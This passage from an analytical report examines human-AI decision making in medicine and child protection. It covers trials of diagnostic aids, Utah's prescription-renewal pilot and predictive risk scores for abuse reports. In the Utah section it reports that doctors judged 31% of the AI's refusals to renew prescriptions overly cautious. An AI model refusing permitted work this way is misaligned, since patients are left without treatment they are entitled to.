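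The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone, but when the AI was more accurate, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment, which would explain both results.

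Showing people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence made no significant difference in these experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement that laws and company policies usually require. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but there were too few to draw a conclusion.

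*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same studies, argues that the poor average result is partly due to experiments that paid too little attention to how people learn. This is plausible, because a radiologist who never finds out which overrides were right cannot improve. Many hospitals probably give clinicians no better feedback than the experiments did.

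Results from medicine alone are similar. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI improved clinicians' performance, but that a clinician with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. According to the abstract, which HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces, junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they made a judgment first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from human-AI teams, but that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

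### Tasks where the clinician adds more

AI doesn't always outperform the clinician. Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, ran a randomised trial with 200 patients at an Israeli hospital. The patients were having electrical tests of their nerves and muscles, which a specialist has to interpret in a written report. For half, a system built on a GPT-4o-class model drafted the report and a doctor revised it. For the rest, a doctor wrote the report without AI.

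Three specialists scored the reports from 0 to 1. The AI's drafts averaged 0.70, and the doctors' reports averaged 0.94 with or without AI. Human review therefore made the drafts much better, but having a draft didn't improve the doctors' reports. The doctors also rated the system only 1.7 out of 5 for reducing their workload.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.94 depends partly on the scoring. Calling a normal test abnormal, or the reverse, brought the maximum penalty. The AI made that mistake in only seven of its 100 reports, so most of its lost marks came from details such as missed findings or the wrong location. The specialists weren't told who had written each report but may have guessed, because the AI's drafts averaged 205 words and the unassisted doctors' reports 77. Newer models would probably write better drafts. Still, a hospital that had read only the studies of written cases might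 have let this system report alone, and the reports would have been much worse.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports less clear results. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. In about half of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed suggestions. The doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, after statistical adjustment. The assisted doctors' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the AI's own suggestions, so there is no clear evidence that the pair did better than the AI's suggestions. Those suggestions depended on the questions the doctors chose to ask, so the study did not test the AI working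 alone.

The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 percentage points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where it fell by 8. If the harm is real, a clinic should switch the assistant off for easy cases. However, the researchers classed a case as easy if unassisted doctors usually got it right, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations. Some cases will have looked easy because those doctors were lucky, which would make the assistant look harmful by comparison.

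The study also helps show how much harm wrong advice does. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 57% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it made the same mistake 40% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and it is much smaller than the 57% that a study without an unassisted group would have reported. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

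### Eye screening without a doctor

In some places the law already lets software give a medical result that no clinician has approved. The longest-established example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a screening system called IDx-DR. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months.

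The trial that supported the authorisation included 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. If 100 of every 1,000 patients screened have more than mild disease, the system would refer about 87 of them and tell about 13 that they don't need to see a specialist yet. No doctor looks at those 13 results, so nobody corrects them that day.

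Several other safeguards replace a doctor's approval of each result. The manufacturer's trial compared the system with expert readings of more detailed images, and the FDA reviewed the results before authorising it. The authorisation covers one disease, in adults who haven't already been diagnosed with it. The software rejects photographs too poor to judge, and a specialist examines everyone it refers, which corrects the false alarms. Retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for the yearly repeat to give the clinic another useful chance to find a missed case, but the same arrangement would be reckless for a condition that can kill within hours.

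The software should also sometimes be compared with no examination rather than with a specialist. Many people with diabetes don't get the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend. For them, software that finds 87% of cases is a large improvement, and requiring a specialist to confirm every result could bring back the shortage that the software was meant to relieve.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

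Utah is trying a less tightly defined approach, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests under an agreement with the state. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). California's new ban on AI independently performing licensed functions would probably prohibit it there.

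The system checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described Utah's prescription-renewal programme as working without physicians once doctors had reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. But after about three months, every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Seven months in, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said that doctors were still in the loop (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI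 prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The published results therefore describe a decision aid, although the state intends it to become autonomous.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and doctors called 31% of those refusals overly cautious.

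The AI would therefore renew 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would hold back about 65 of these, and the second doctor would approve about 43 of those 65 and share the first doctor's doubts about the other 22. If the second doctor is always right, the first doctor introduces more errors than they correct, so review reduces accuracy. But a needless question only delays the patient briefly, while a wrong renewal might keep them on a drug that has become dangerous for months, so review could easily still be worthwhile.

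These figures measure agreement between the AI and doctors who work for its maker, so they don't show that the renewals were safe. The 97% is especially generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approves it. Utah has started an independent review. In its three-month update, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit.

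In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that members had learned of it only after the system was live. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board. By October, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

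In the second phase of the Doctronic pilot, doctors will check a sample of 10% of cases, and in the third a random sample. The AI will still be limited in which drugs it may renew and will still have to send uncertain cases to a doctor. The company also has malpractice insurance for the system. Sampling can show whether the system is getting worse. If 2% of renewals are wrong, a random check of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one wrong renewal. But sampling protects individual patients much less. Both doctors doubted 22 renewals per 1,000 requests. A 10% sample would include about two of those, and the other 20 would go to the pharmacy before any doctor had seen them.

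## Do child-protection workers decide better with a risk score?

Child-protection workers seldom learn whether their decisions were right, whereas doctors can often check a diagnosis later with a biopsy or a second scan. If a worker closes a report and nobody calls about the child again, the child may be safe, or someone may be hurting the child undetected. To find out whether a risk score helps these workers, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the agency's own decisions, and few studies have had one.

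### A decision made in minutes

American child-protection agencies handle about four million calls a year. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes how one large county in Colorado handles its share. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and most reports go to a team of about five people who meet the next weekday morning. One member looks up the family's history while another takes notes. The team then talks until everyone agrees on whether to send an investigator. It sends one for about 30% of reports. Some of the other families get a voluntary visit, but many never learn that anyone reported them.

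In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) timed similar meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report, including about three on the family's history, four and a half on the caller's account and three on their first discussion. Most reports were ambiguous. Callers left out important details, divorcing parents accused each other, and teams could lack the time to make sense of a long family history.

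Teams and call workers miss many children. Grimon and Mills calculate from Californian records that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

### How the score works

The score in the Colorado county is based on the family's past and not on what the new caller alleges. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group in Auckland, built it from about 500,000 records of children in reports made between 2010 and 2014. They gave the model several hundred facts about each child and household, mostly about earlier contact with child protection. They left out race, ethnicity and disability, and had to leave out the text of the current allegation because the state's servers don't receive it.

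The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts to estimate a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Each *x* is a fact, such as the number of earlier reports, and each *b* is its weight. A weight of 0.7 on the number of earlier reports would mean that each earlier report roughly doubles the odds of removal. The computer picks the weights that best fit past cases.

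With hundreds of facts available, some will match past removals by coincidence. The developers therefore used a regularised version called the lasso, which adds a penalty for every weight in proportion to its size. A fact gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty, so many facts end up with a weight of zero.

The software then sorts children into 20 bands, from 1 for the lowest risk to 20 for the highest. The chance of removal rises unevenly across the bands: it is less than 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% for a 15, and 48% for a 20. Even at the top score, the authorities leave slightly more than half of the children at home. The screen shows these percentages, but workers in both Colorado counties talked only about the score.

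If we randomly pick one child whom the authorities later removed and one whom they didn't, the model ranks the first as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is useful, but a team that followed it blindly would make many mistakes.

### Why removal isn't the same as harm

The developers would have preferred to predict abuse itself, but nobody has a complete record of it, so they chose removal, one of the most reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's files. Allegheny County also tried predicting whether the same child would be reported again, but later dropped that model. High scores on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to a review by the county's human services department, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models* (2024). For example, a quarrelsome neighbour can repeatedly report a child who is safe.

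Removal has its own problem because it depends on what officials decide. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) cite Michigan research that found calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. A model trained on such decisions can reproduce this pattern even without data on a child's race, because other facts in the file correlate with race.

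Even with a perfect forecast of harm, a team wouldn't know where a visit would do the most good. For example, a boy with a score of 20 whose family already sees a caseworker every week would gain little from another investigation, while a toddler with a score of 6 whose mother's violent new partner has just moved in might gain a great deal. The law also limits what a score can justify. In Colorado, a team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse however low the score, and shouldn't investigate a family with a high score if the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

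### A trial with hospital records

From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly divided reported families into two groups. Teams could see the score for one group but not for the other, and a family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes for at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

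The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, which the tool's developers did not have. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.17 hospital admissions for injury. Children in the group with scores averaged about 0.03 fewer, a 21% reduction, or roughly one fewer admission for every 30 children. If the score made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

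Injuries were one of six kinds of hospital visit that the researchers had named in advance as possible signs of maltreatment. Others included drug exposure and emergency visits that good care at home might have prevented. All six became less common. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children removed from home during the trial and other children. But the researchers hadn't decided in advance how to combine the six, and one other way of counting gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). The biggest change was in the share of children with the most visits of these kinds, which fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, though the researchers hadn't planned this test either.

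None of these results would be convincing alone, but they are consistent with each other, and an accident in the trial supports them. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, a team tried to look up the score but couldn't load it. Those children did no better than the children in the other group, which is what we would expect if the score itself was helping.

The tool's builders were closely involved in the trial, which is part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the random assignment. It also made a coding error that affected how it assigned some families, and the analysis adjusts for this. Grimon and Mills work at other universities, registered their plan beforehand and used outcome data that the builders didn't control. This partly addresses the concern about independence, but a repeat by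 a team with no link to the builders would still be useful.

### What the teams did with it

Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when the team could see the score, and the total number of investigations didn't rise. If the score helped, it must have helped teams choose better among children with similar scores.

Grimon and Mills tested this by comparing later hospital visits among children whom the teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment had made the groups with and without the score alike, and nobody intervened for these children, so any difference must come from which children the teams had chosen to investigate. The children left uninvestigated later suffered less harm when the team had the score. Investigators, who had not been told the scores, also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6%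 when it did not.

The teams' notes may show how this happened. When teams could see the score, they wrote more often about siblings and custody, and used more words that compare the present with the past, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to add up a family's history, so they could ask what had changed. Almost all of the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

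This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The changes in wording were only about 7%, and a model trained to predict whether a team had the score from the topics in its notes did little better than chance. Any number on the screen might have reminded workers to think about the past. The trial can't rule that out, because no team saw a random number.

### Would the score do better alone?

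No county could choose investigations by score alone, because the law requires some that the score would not trigger. Grimon and Mills simulated this policy instead. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by risk, and assumed that investigators visited the 30% at highest risk. This produced four kinds of case, each requiring a different assumption about how the child would have fared.

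| | Score would send an investigator | Score would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Team sent one** | Use what really happened | Assume the child does no worse without the visit |
| **Team did not** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the visit | Use what really happened |

The assumption at the top right, that no child suffers when the score rules out a visit the team wanted, favors the score. Even so, teams with the score did somewhat better than the score alone, unless a visit brings an implausibly large benefit. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the simulation shows that leaving the decision to the score would probably not have helped, but not that it would have hurt. Using the score alone would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

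A milder option is to require an investigation when the score is very high. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and were not investigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so this rule could have led workers to investigate some children who were later badly hurt. With the tool, the figure was 0.1, apparently because the teams had already found most of the children the rule would protect.

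This kind of complementarity was rare in the medical experiments, and the tool's design may explain it. The score didn't use what was said in the phone call, and every worker knew this, so they always had something to add and a good idea of when to trust their own judgment.

### Two changed minds in Douglas County

In Douglas County, however, a similar score seems to have rarely changed decisions. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcribed recordings of 207 reports, some of which went to teams with the score, and found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had closed a report about a child with cuts that might have been scratches. After seeing a score of 16, one worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse. In the other, the team had planned to do nothing more about an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score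 of 20 made one worker uncomfortable enough to alert the colleagues on that case.

Otherwise the teams mostly explained the scores away. They welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and never questioned them. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one worker called "useless". When a score surprised them, they said that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to alcohol, or that it left out the current call. Some of these objections were sound, but others came from misunderstanding the tool, and a few workers admitted that they hadn't read the training material. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although this version didn't use criminal records.

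The teams may have relied too little on the score, but the transcripts don't record what later happened to the children, so nobody can tell how many scores the teams were right to dismiss. The timing may also matter. In Douglas County, teams looked at the score after they had discussed the case and reached a view, whereas in Grimon and Mills' trial they looked before the discussion. Seeing the score earlier can change what teams discuss, rather than only confirm or challenge a decision they have already made. When teams see it late, transcripts may show few changes of mind even if the score is useful. Nobody has compared the two orders directly in child protection.

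The recordings came from a larger randomised trial of the Douglas County tool by Fitzpatrick and colleagues. Teams with the score talked for slightly less time and, as Eiermann and colleagues report, were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The trial couldn't show whether children were safer, because the pandemic disrupted it and the county randomised teams each day rather than assigning each family to one group. A family without a score in March might well get one in May. Grimon and Mills avoided the second problem by keeping each family in the same group.

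### Results from other counties

In a third trial, the score did change decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors used the score to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services when the supervisor had the score, and little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment became less common. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial gaps grew.

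Fewer later reports are a good sign but weaker evidence than fewer injuries. Reports can fall simply because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom callers would report. They also depend on who sees the child. In the Colorado trial, later reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools and similar sources rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. The rise in foster care could also make a score that predicts removal look more accurate than it is. If supervisors remove more high-scoring children because of their scores, those removals will count as correct predictions.

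In another large western county, a technical limit meant the computer system could show scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created a natural experiment. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared the two using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and put more of the rest on a less intrusive track. They handled high-risk families no differently. The effects were small and faded over time, perhaps because workers returned to their old routines. Vaithianathan, again, is one of the tool's builders.

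Other kinds of tools have a poorer record. According to *The Number That Knocks*, an investigation by the advocacy group Project Milk Carton, a statewide evaluation published in 2022 found no evidence that a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback reduced severe maltreatment. Illinois had already abandoned that tool, and Los Angeles had dropped a different one that raised too many false alarms. The encouraging trials therefore support a particular design, in which a team gets a summary of the family's history and makes its own judgment about the new allegation. They provide little evidence about software that tries to identify the few children who will die.

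### How Allegheny's workers handled wrong scores

Allegheny County gives its score more weight, because a worker needs a supervisor's agreement to close a report that the tool has flagged as very high risk. In a later and larger analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the county introduced the tool in 2016, the share of reports investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that should have been flagged and fell from 61% to 49% among the others. These workers' decisions clearly moved towards the score, unlike those of the Colorado teams.

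When the glitch fed wrong inputs to the tool and the displayed score was too low, workers investigated those reports more often than correctly scored reports with the same true level of risk. Agencies then offered services to more of those families, which suggests that the workers had been right to worry. Workers could judge the risk themselves because they could still read the correct records in the county's database, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether someone who has only ever worked with a score would look as carefully, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills gives some reason for doubt.

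Wrongly high scores may have caused more trouble. Workers investigated most of the reports flagged by mistake, and those investigations led to services less often than similar ones did. This looks like automation bias, made worse by the need to ask a supervisor. But there were only 41 such reports, too few to be sure. The glitch also didn't affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't see.

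### The argument over race

In 2022 the Associated Press reported concerns that tools like Allegheny's could harden racial disparities, drawing partly on research at Carnegie Mellon University. The county disputed several points, and its page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* also links to a response in which the Carnegie Mellon researchers corrected the report's account of their work. Much of this quarrel turns on what to compare. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the share of reports that led, or would have led, to an investigation:

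| | Reports involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The score alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Following the score alone would have widened the gap to 15 points. The workers' actual decisions left it unchanged at 9 points because they relied on things other than the score for every family.

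Rittenhouse and colleagues used records up to 2020 and estimated that the tool cut the gap in investigations by about 3 percentage points, from 11, and closed roughly half of the gap in removals within three months. Most of the change came from reports with high scores, where the flag makes investigation the default. The earlier figures don't really contradict this. De-Arteaga and colleagues' estimate for flagged reports is in the same direction but is too imprecise to count as a finding. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who wrote the newer paper with Rittenhouse, lead the research programme behind these tools.

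The county-commissioned *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that the gap in case openings between Black and white children narrowed because the county opened more cases for white children. That is good if those white children needed help, but it isn't what parents who complain of too many investigations want. The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), also found smaller racial differences and attributed them to the tool together with changes in policy and practice around it.

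The Colorado trial included only 170 Black children, too few to settle the matter. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate if the child was Black, while teams with the tool investigated Black children and other children at similar rates. An effect that large would be remarkable, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills have also withdrawn a stronger claim. Earlier drafts reported a highly statistically significant narrowing of the differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children, but the significance depended on a quirk of the statistical software. The estimates still show a narrowing, though it could be due to chance.

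### What the critics object to

Critics argue that the records themselves are biased, so a worker who checks the score against the file is relying on the same biased information. A mother who lives in public housing often sees social workers, clinic staff and police officers, all of whom must report suspicions. Over the years she will collect more reports than an equally good mother who pays privately for childcare and therapy, and a model that counts reports will give her a higher risk score. Even an investigation that finds nothing adds another entry to her file.

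New York City's child-protection agency has used predictive software since 2018, and its original model scores families on 279 variables, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a highly critical account. The developers trained the model on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child suffered severe harm, so it avoids some of the problems of predicting removal. But the variables include the neighbourhood, the mother's age, how the family manages money and whether a parent suffered abuse as a child. Earlier contact with the agency also counts, even if investigators found nothing.

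Some of these facts probably help to predict harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that poverty causes maltreatment. That makes the objection harder to answer, because using a variable can improve the forecast and still penalize a mother for being poor. The evidence also doesn't settle how the agency should respond to a high score. If the child is in danger because the family lacks food, a grocery voucher may protect the child better than an investigator.

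There is a similar dispute over disability in Allegheny County, whose tool has used behavioural health records. Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* described the US Justice Department's scrutiny of how the tool treats people with disabilities and mental illness. NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against needless removals, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a suit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The couple are suing individuals, not the tool's makers, but NCCPR expects the tool to be at issue if the case goes to trial.

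Families seldom have a chance to object to a score. In the Colorado county, the full list of possible inputs is public, but the county and the designers have agreed to keep secret which inputs the finished model uses. Workers see the score but no explanation of why it is high. In New York, according to Project Milk Carton, families, their lawyers and even caseworkers don't learn that a score exists. A father who doesn't know about the score can't point out that the agency has confused him with his brother, so his claim to be heard protects him less than it seems to.

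### How the agencies reply

New York's agency says its models don't need public oversight because they only select cases for staff to review, and staff make the final decisions. That argument depends on staff being able to disagree with the models. There is evidence from Colorado and Allegheny County that workers depart from the score, often for good reasons. If caseworkers in New York don't know about the score, they can't correct it, although a reviewer who receives the case still might.

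Defenders of the tools also point out that workers without a score are biased and already read the same records in a hurry. The racial gap in Allegheny County existed before the tool. In Colorado, higher scores went with more hospital-recorded harm in each of the racial, ethnic and income groups that Grimon and Mills examined, so the score wasn't just measuring how closely officials watched a family. The finding is a fair answer to the claim that scores are worthless for disadvantaged families, but it doesn't show that the score is equally accurate for everyone or address concerns about secrecy.

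The federal government has sided with the agencies. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million to state, territorial and tribal agencies that want to try these tools (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). It says the tools can identify low-risk families who don't belong in the system, as well as children in danger (Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*, 2026). The evidence that the tools spare low-risk families is mixed. Investigations of lower-risk families fell in Allegheny County and fell slightly and temporarily in the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, but the total number of investigations didn't fall in the Colorado trial.

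Ten agencies have since won awards, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. The grant terms set each award at $400,000 to $600,000. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over its first two years, so each award could pay for a similar tool and leave some money for a proper trial. But a single agency may be too small to learn much. Even with 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. The ten agencies would learn far more if they randomised families in the same way and pooled their results.

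## How have human checks failed children?

Individual cases can explain how one child comes to harm while an agency has her name, her history and perhaps a score on file, which randomised trials can't do because they compare thousands of families. In most of the cases below, a person made the decision or checked the alarm. The cases differ in what that person lacked and in how much the software contributed.

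### A score of 39% in Mie Prefecture

In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Tsu, a city in Japan's Mie Prefecture, and the next month police arrested her mother. Fifteen months before the girl's death, the local child guidance centre, which handles abuse reports, had decided to leave her at home. The centre's AI tool gave her case a figure of 39%.

The Japan Times reported in July 2023 that officials had based their decision on the tool. Fox News gave a similar account but mistook the officials for police. It quoted the governor, Katsuyuki Ichimi, as saying that the AI figures "are only for reference". He also said that AI plays a large role now that more of the staff lack experience. These statements are in tension, because inexperienced staff are the least able to treat a number as only a reference.

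The 39% was the share of similar past cases in which officials had taken the child into temporary custody. The tool found those cases by comparing answers on the prefecture's risk assessment sheet. The figure therefore described what officials had done, whatever their reasons, and not the chance that the mother would hurt her daughter. One possible reason for leaving a child at home is a full shelter, and Mie's shelters had 35 places in total.

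The 39% figure was also higher than it sounds. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) reports that in the year from April 2022, centres across Japan handled 214,843 abuse reports and took children into custody over abuse 29,860 times, a rate of about 14%. The comparison is rough, since Mie may have used custody more readily than other prefectures. Still, a case at 39% resembled ones that officials had taken unusually seriously, and a caseworker who saw only a number below half might have concluded the opposite.

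Officials seem to have decided against custody before anyone saw the AI's result. Mie's review committee on child-abuse deaths (2024) found that they had hardly used the AI analysis in the decision. Results normally arrived the next day, and login records showed no sign that the caseworker or their superiors had looked at the result on the day of the decision. According to Kishimoto and Kudo's reconstruction, the centre made its decision and ran the tool the day after. They argue that the press made the AI a scapegoat and drew attention away from the officials' own judgment.

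So the AI was in use when this decision was made, but it didn't cause it. It is harder to say whether the number reassured anyone afterwards. The centre's director later said the number had felt about right, and the login evidence covers only the first day.

### What the officials didn't look at

The officials had the power to take the girl into custody but lacked information, mostly because they didn't collect it. In February 2022 her nursery reported bruises on both cheeks and both ears, and the girl said that her mother had hurt her. Under national guidance, officials should have gone to see the child. According to the review committee, they went to the mother first, talked to her at the front door, and never looked at the bed or the toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. They trusted the mother's polite response to their advice.

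On the risk assessment sheet, they ticked "no" for items they hadn't checked. A tool that matches cases on the sheet can't distinguish those items from ones that were checked and ruled out, so it may have produced the 39% by comparing the girl with children who were safer than she was. If so, the human error lowered the score. The committee didn't estimate what the score would have been with honest answers.

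Mie already had a simpler safeguard, a checklist it developed after two young children died in 2012. METI Journal's *Utilizing AI to better protect children, anticipate child abuse risks* (2019) explains that officials had to consider custody if any one of 15 items applied, such as bruising above the neck. Another item was losing contact with the parent or child, according to the Mie Prefectural Child Guidance Center's slides on introducing the AI system. The slides also tell staff to accept that custody will sometimes turn out to have been unnecessary.

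The first item applied in February 2022. Officials considered custody then but recorded too little about why they rejected it. The second item applied for much of the following year, if the list was still in force, and nobody considered custody again.

| When | What people knew | What the centre did |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2022 | The mother said that the girl didn't need to have her as a mother | Planned a home visit, which Covid delayed and which lapsed when the caseworker changed |
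| August 2022 | The girl had not attended nursery since 11 July, and the nursery asked for a home visit | Made no visit |
| December 2022 | She was still absent and had missed a health check, and the nursery asked again | Rang the mother without reaching her, and confirmed that the eldest sister was at school |
| February 2023 | The mother had stopped sending the nursery absence messages | Checked on the sister again |
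| 17 May 2023 | The centre realised that it had not seen the girl for about ten months | Two days later, told the city to schedule a visit |

Until the mother called an ambulance on 25 May, the centre was nominally monitoring the girl through a scheme in which experienced welfare workers visit nurseries and schools to ask about children. They visited her nursery four times, three of them after she had stopped attending. This arrangement put a human on the loop, but nobody had decided beforehand which finding should lead to a home visit, so the centre received the reports and took no action.

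The AI couldn't have alerted officials either. They didn't meet the family, so they had no new information to enter, and the girl's score stayed at 39% for more than a year, even though a child who drops out of sight is in more danger.

A nursery worker visited the home in late January 2023 and saw the girl playing with a sister. The review committee points out that child-protection staff look for things other visitors may miss, such as a child's smell, weight, and the condition of their skin and nails. The girl had gained almost no weight in her first year at nursery. The nursery had the measurements, but neither it nor the agencies treated them as a warning.

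Afterwards the prefecture made face-to-face safety checks the norm and moved children who don't attend nursery or school from three-monthly to monthly checks, according to its *Implementing Measures to Prevent a Recurrence*. It also told staff to check the AI's risk assessments consistently, and the committee hopes that better systems and training will make the tool more useful. The case supports the changes to safety checks much more strongly than the changes to how staff use the AI. Seeing the 39% a day earlier probably wouldn't have changed officials' decision, since it agreed with the one they had already reached.

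### A tool that officials stopped before launch

Meanwhile, Japan's national government was developing a different tool, on which it spent about 1 billion yen from 2021. Developers trained it on about 5,000 abuse records. A worker would answer 91 questions about a case, and the tool would score the need for custody and the risk of repeated abuse, each from 0 to 100.

Nomura Research Institute (2025), in *Research on the Use of Digital Technology in Child Guidance Centre Work*, tested a custody scoring tool with ten local governments in the autumn of 2024. The governments' child guidance centres entered what they had known at the time about 100 past cases, and senior staff said whether the custody score seemed sound.

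| Senior staff's view of the custody score | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sound | 37 |
| Too low | 41 |
| Too high | 13 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 |
| Could not judge | 1 |

Newspapers reported 62 doubtful scores and the evaluation reports 63, apparently because only the evaluation counted the last case. The Yomiuri Shimbun described a child who said their mother "almost killed me" and who scored 2 to 3.

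The questions explain much of this. Most recorded only whether something was present, so a light scratch got the same answer as a mix of old and new bruises. An earlier report of something minor counted the same as repeated reports of serious violence. Severe weight loss could go unrecorded if it fell short of a fixed medical threshold, and there was nowhere to enter a child's fear of a parent. Some scores were too high because the tool didn't factor in a grandmother who could take the child in. More training data wouldn't have fixed these problems, because the missing facts were never entered into the model.

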